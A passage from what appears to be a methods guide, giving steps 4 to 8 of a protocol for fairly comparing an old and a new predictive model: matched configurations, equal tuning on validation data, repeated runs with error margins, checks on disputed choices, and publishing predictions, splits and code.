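4. Run the old and new models under the new configuration, and under the old one too if possible. If the old model can't be run but its predictions are available, compare both models on the sites and dates they share, and list the differences that remain.
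5. Give both models the same number of tuning attempts, using validation data only. Better still, ask the old model's developers to set it up, as the organizers of the Great Lakes comparison did with each group.
6. Train each model several times. Resample the test sites or years, and report the gain with its margin of error.
7. Repeat the comparison for the two or three choices that other researchers are most likely to dispute, and report all the gains.
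8. Publish the predictions, the row numbers of the split, the code and a completed checklist.

If neither step 3 nor step 4 is possible, the author can still report the published scores, but only in a separate table that lists the mismatches, and without claiming an improvement.
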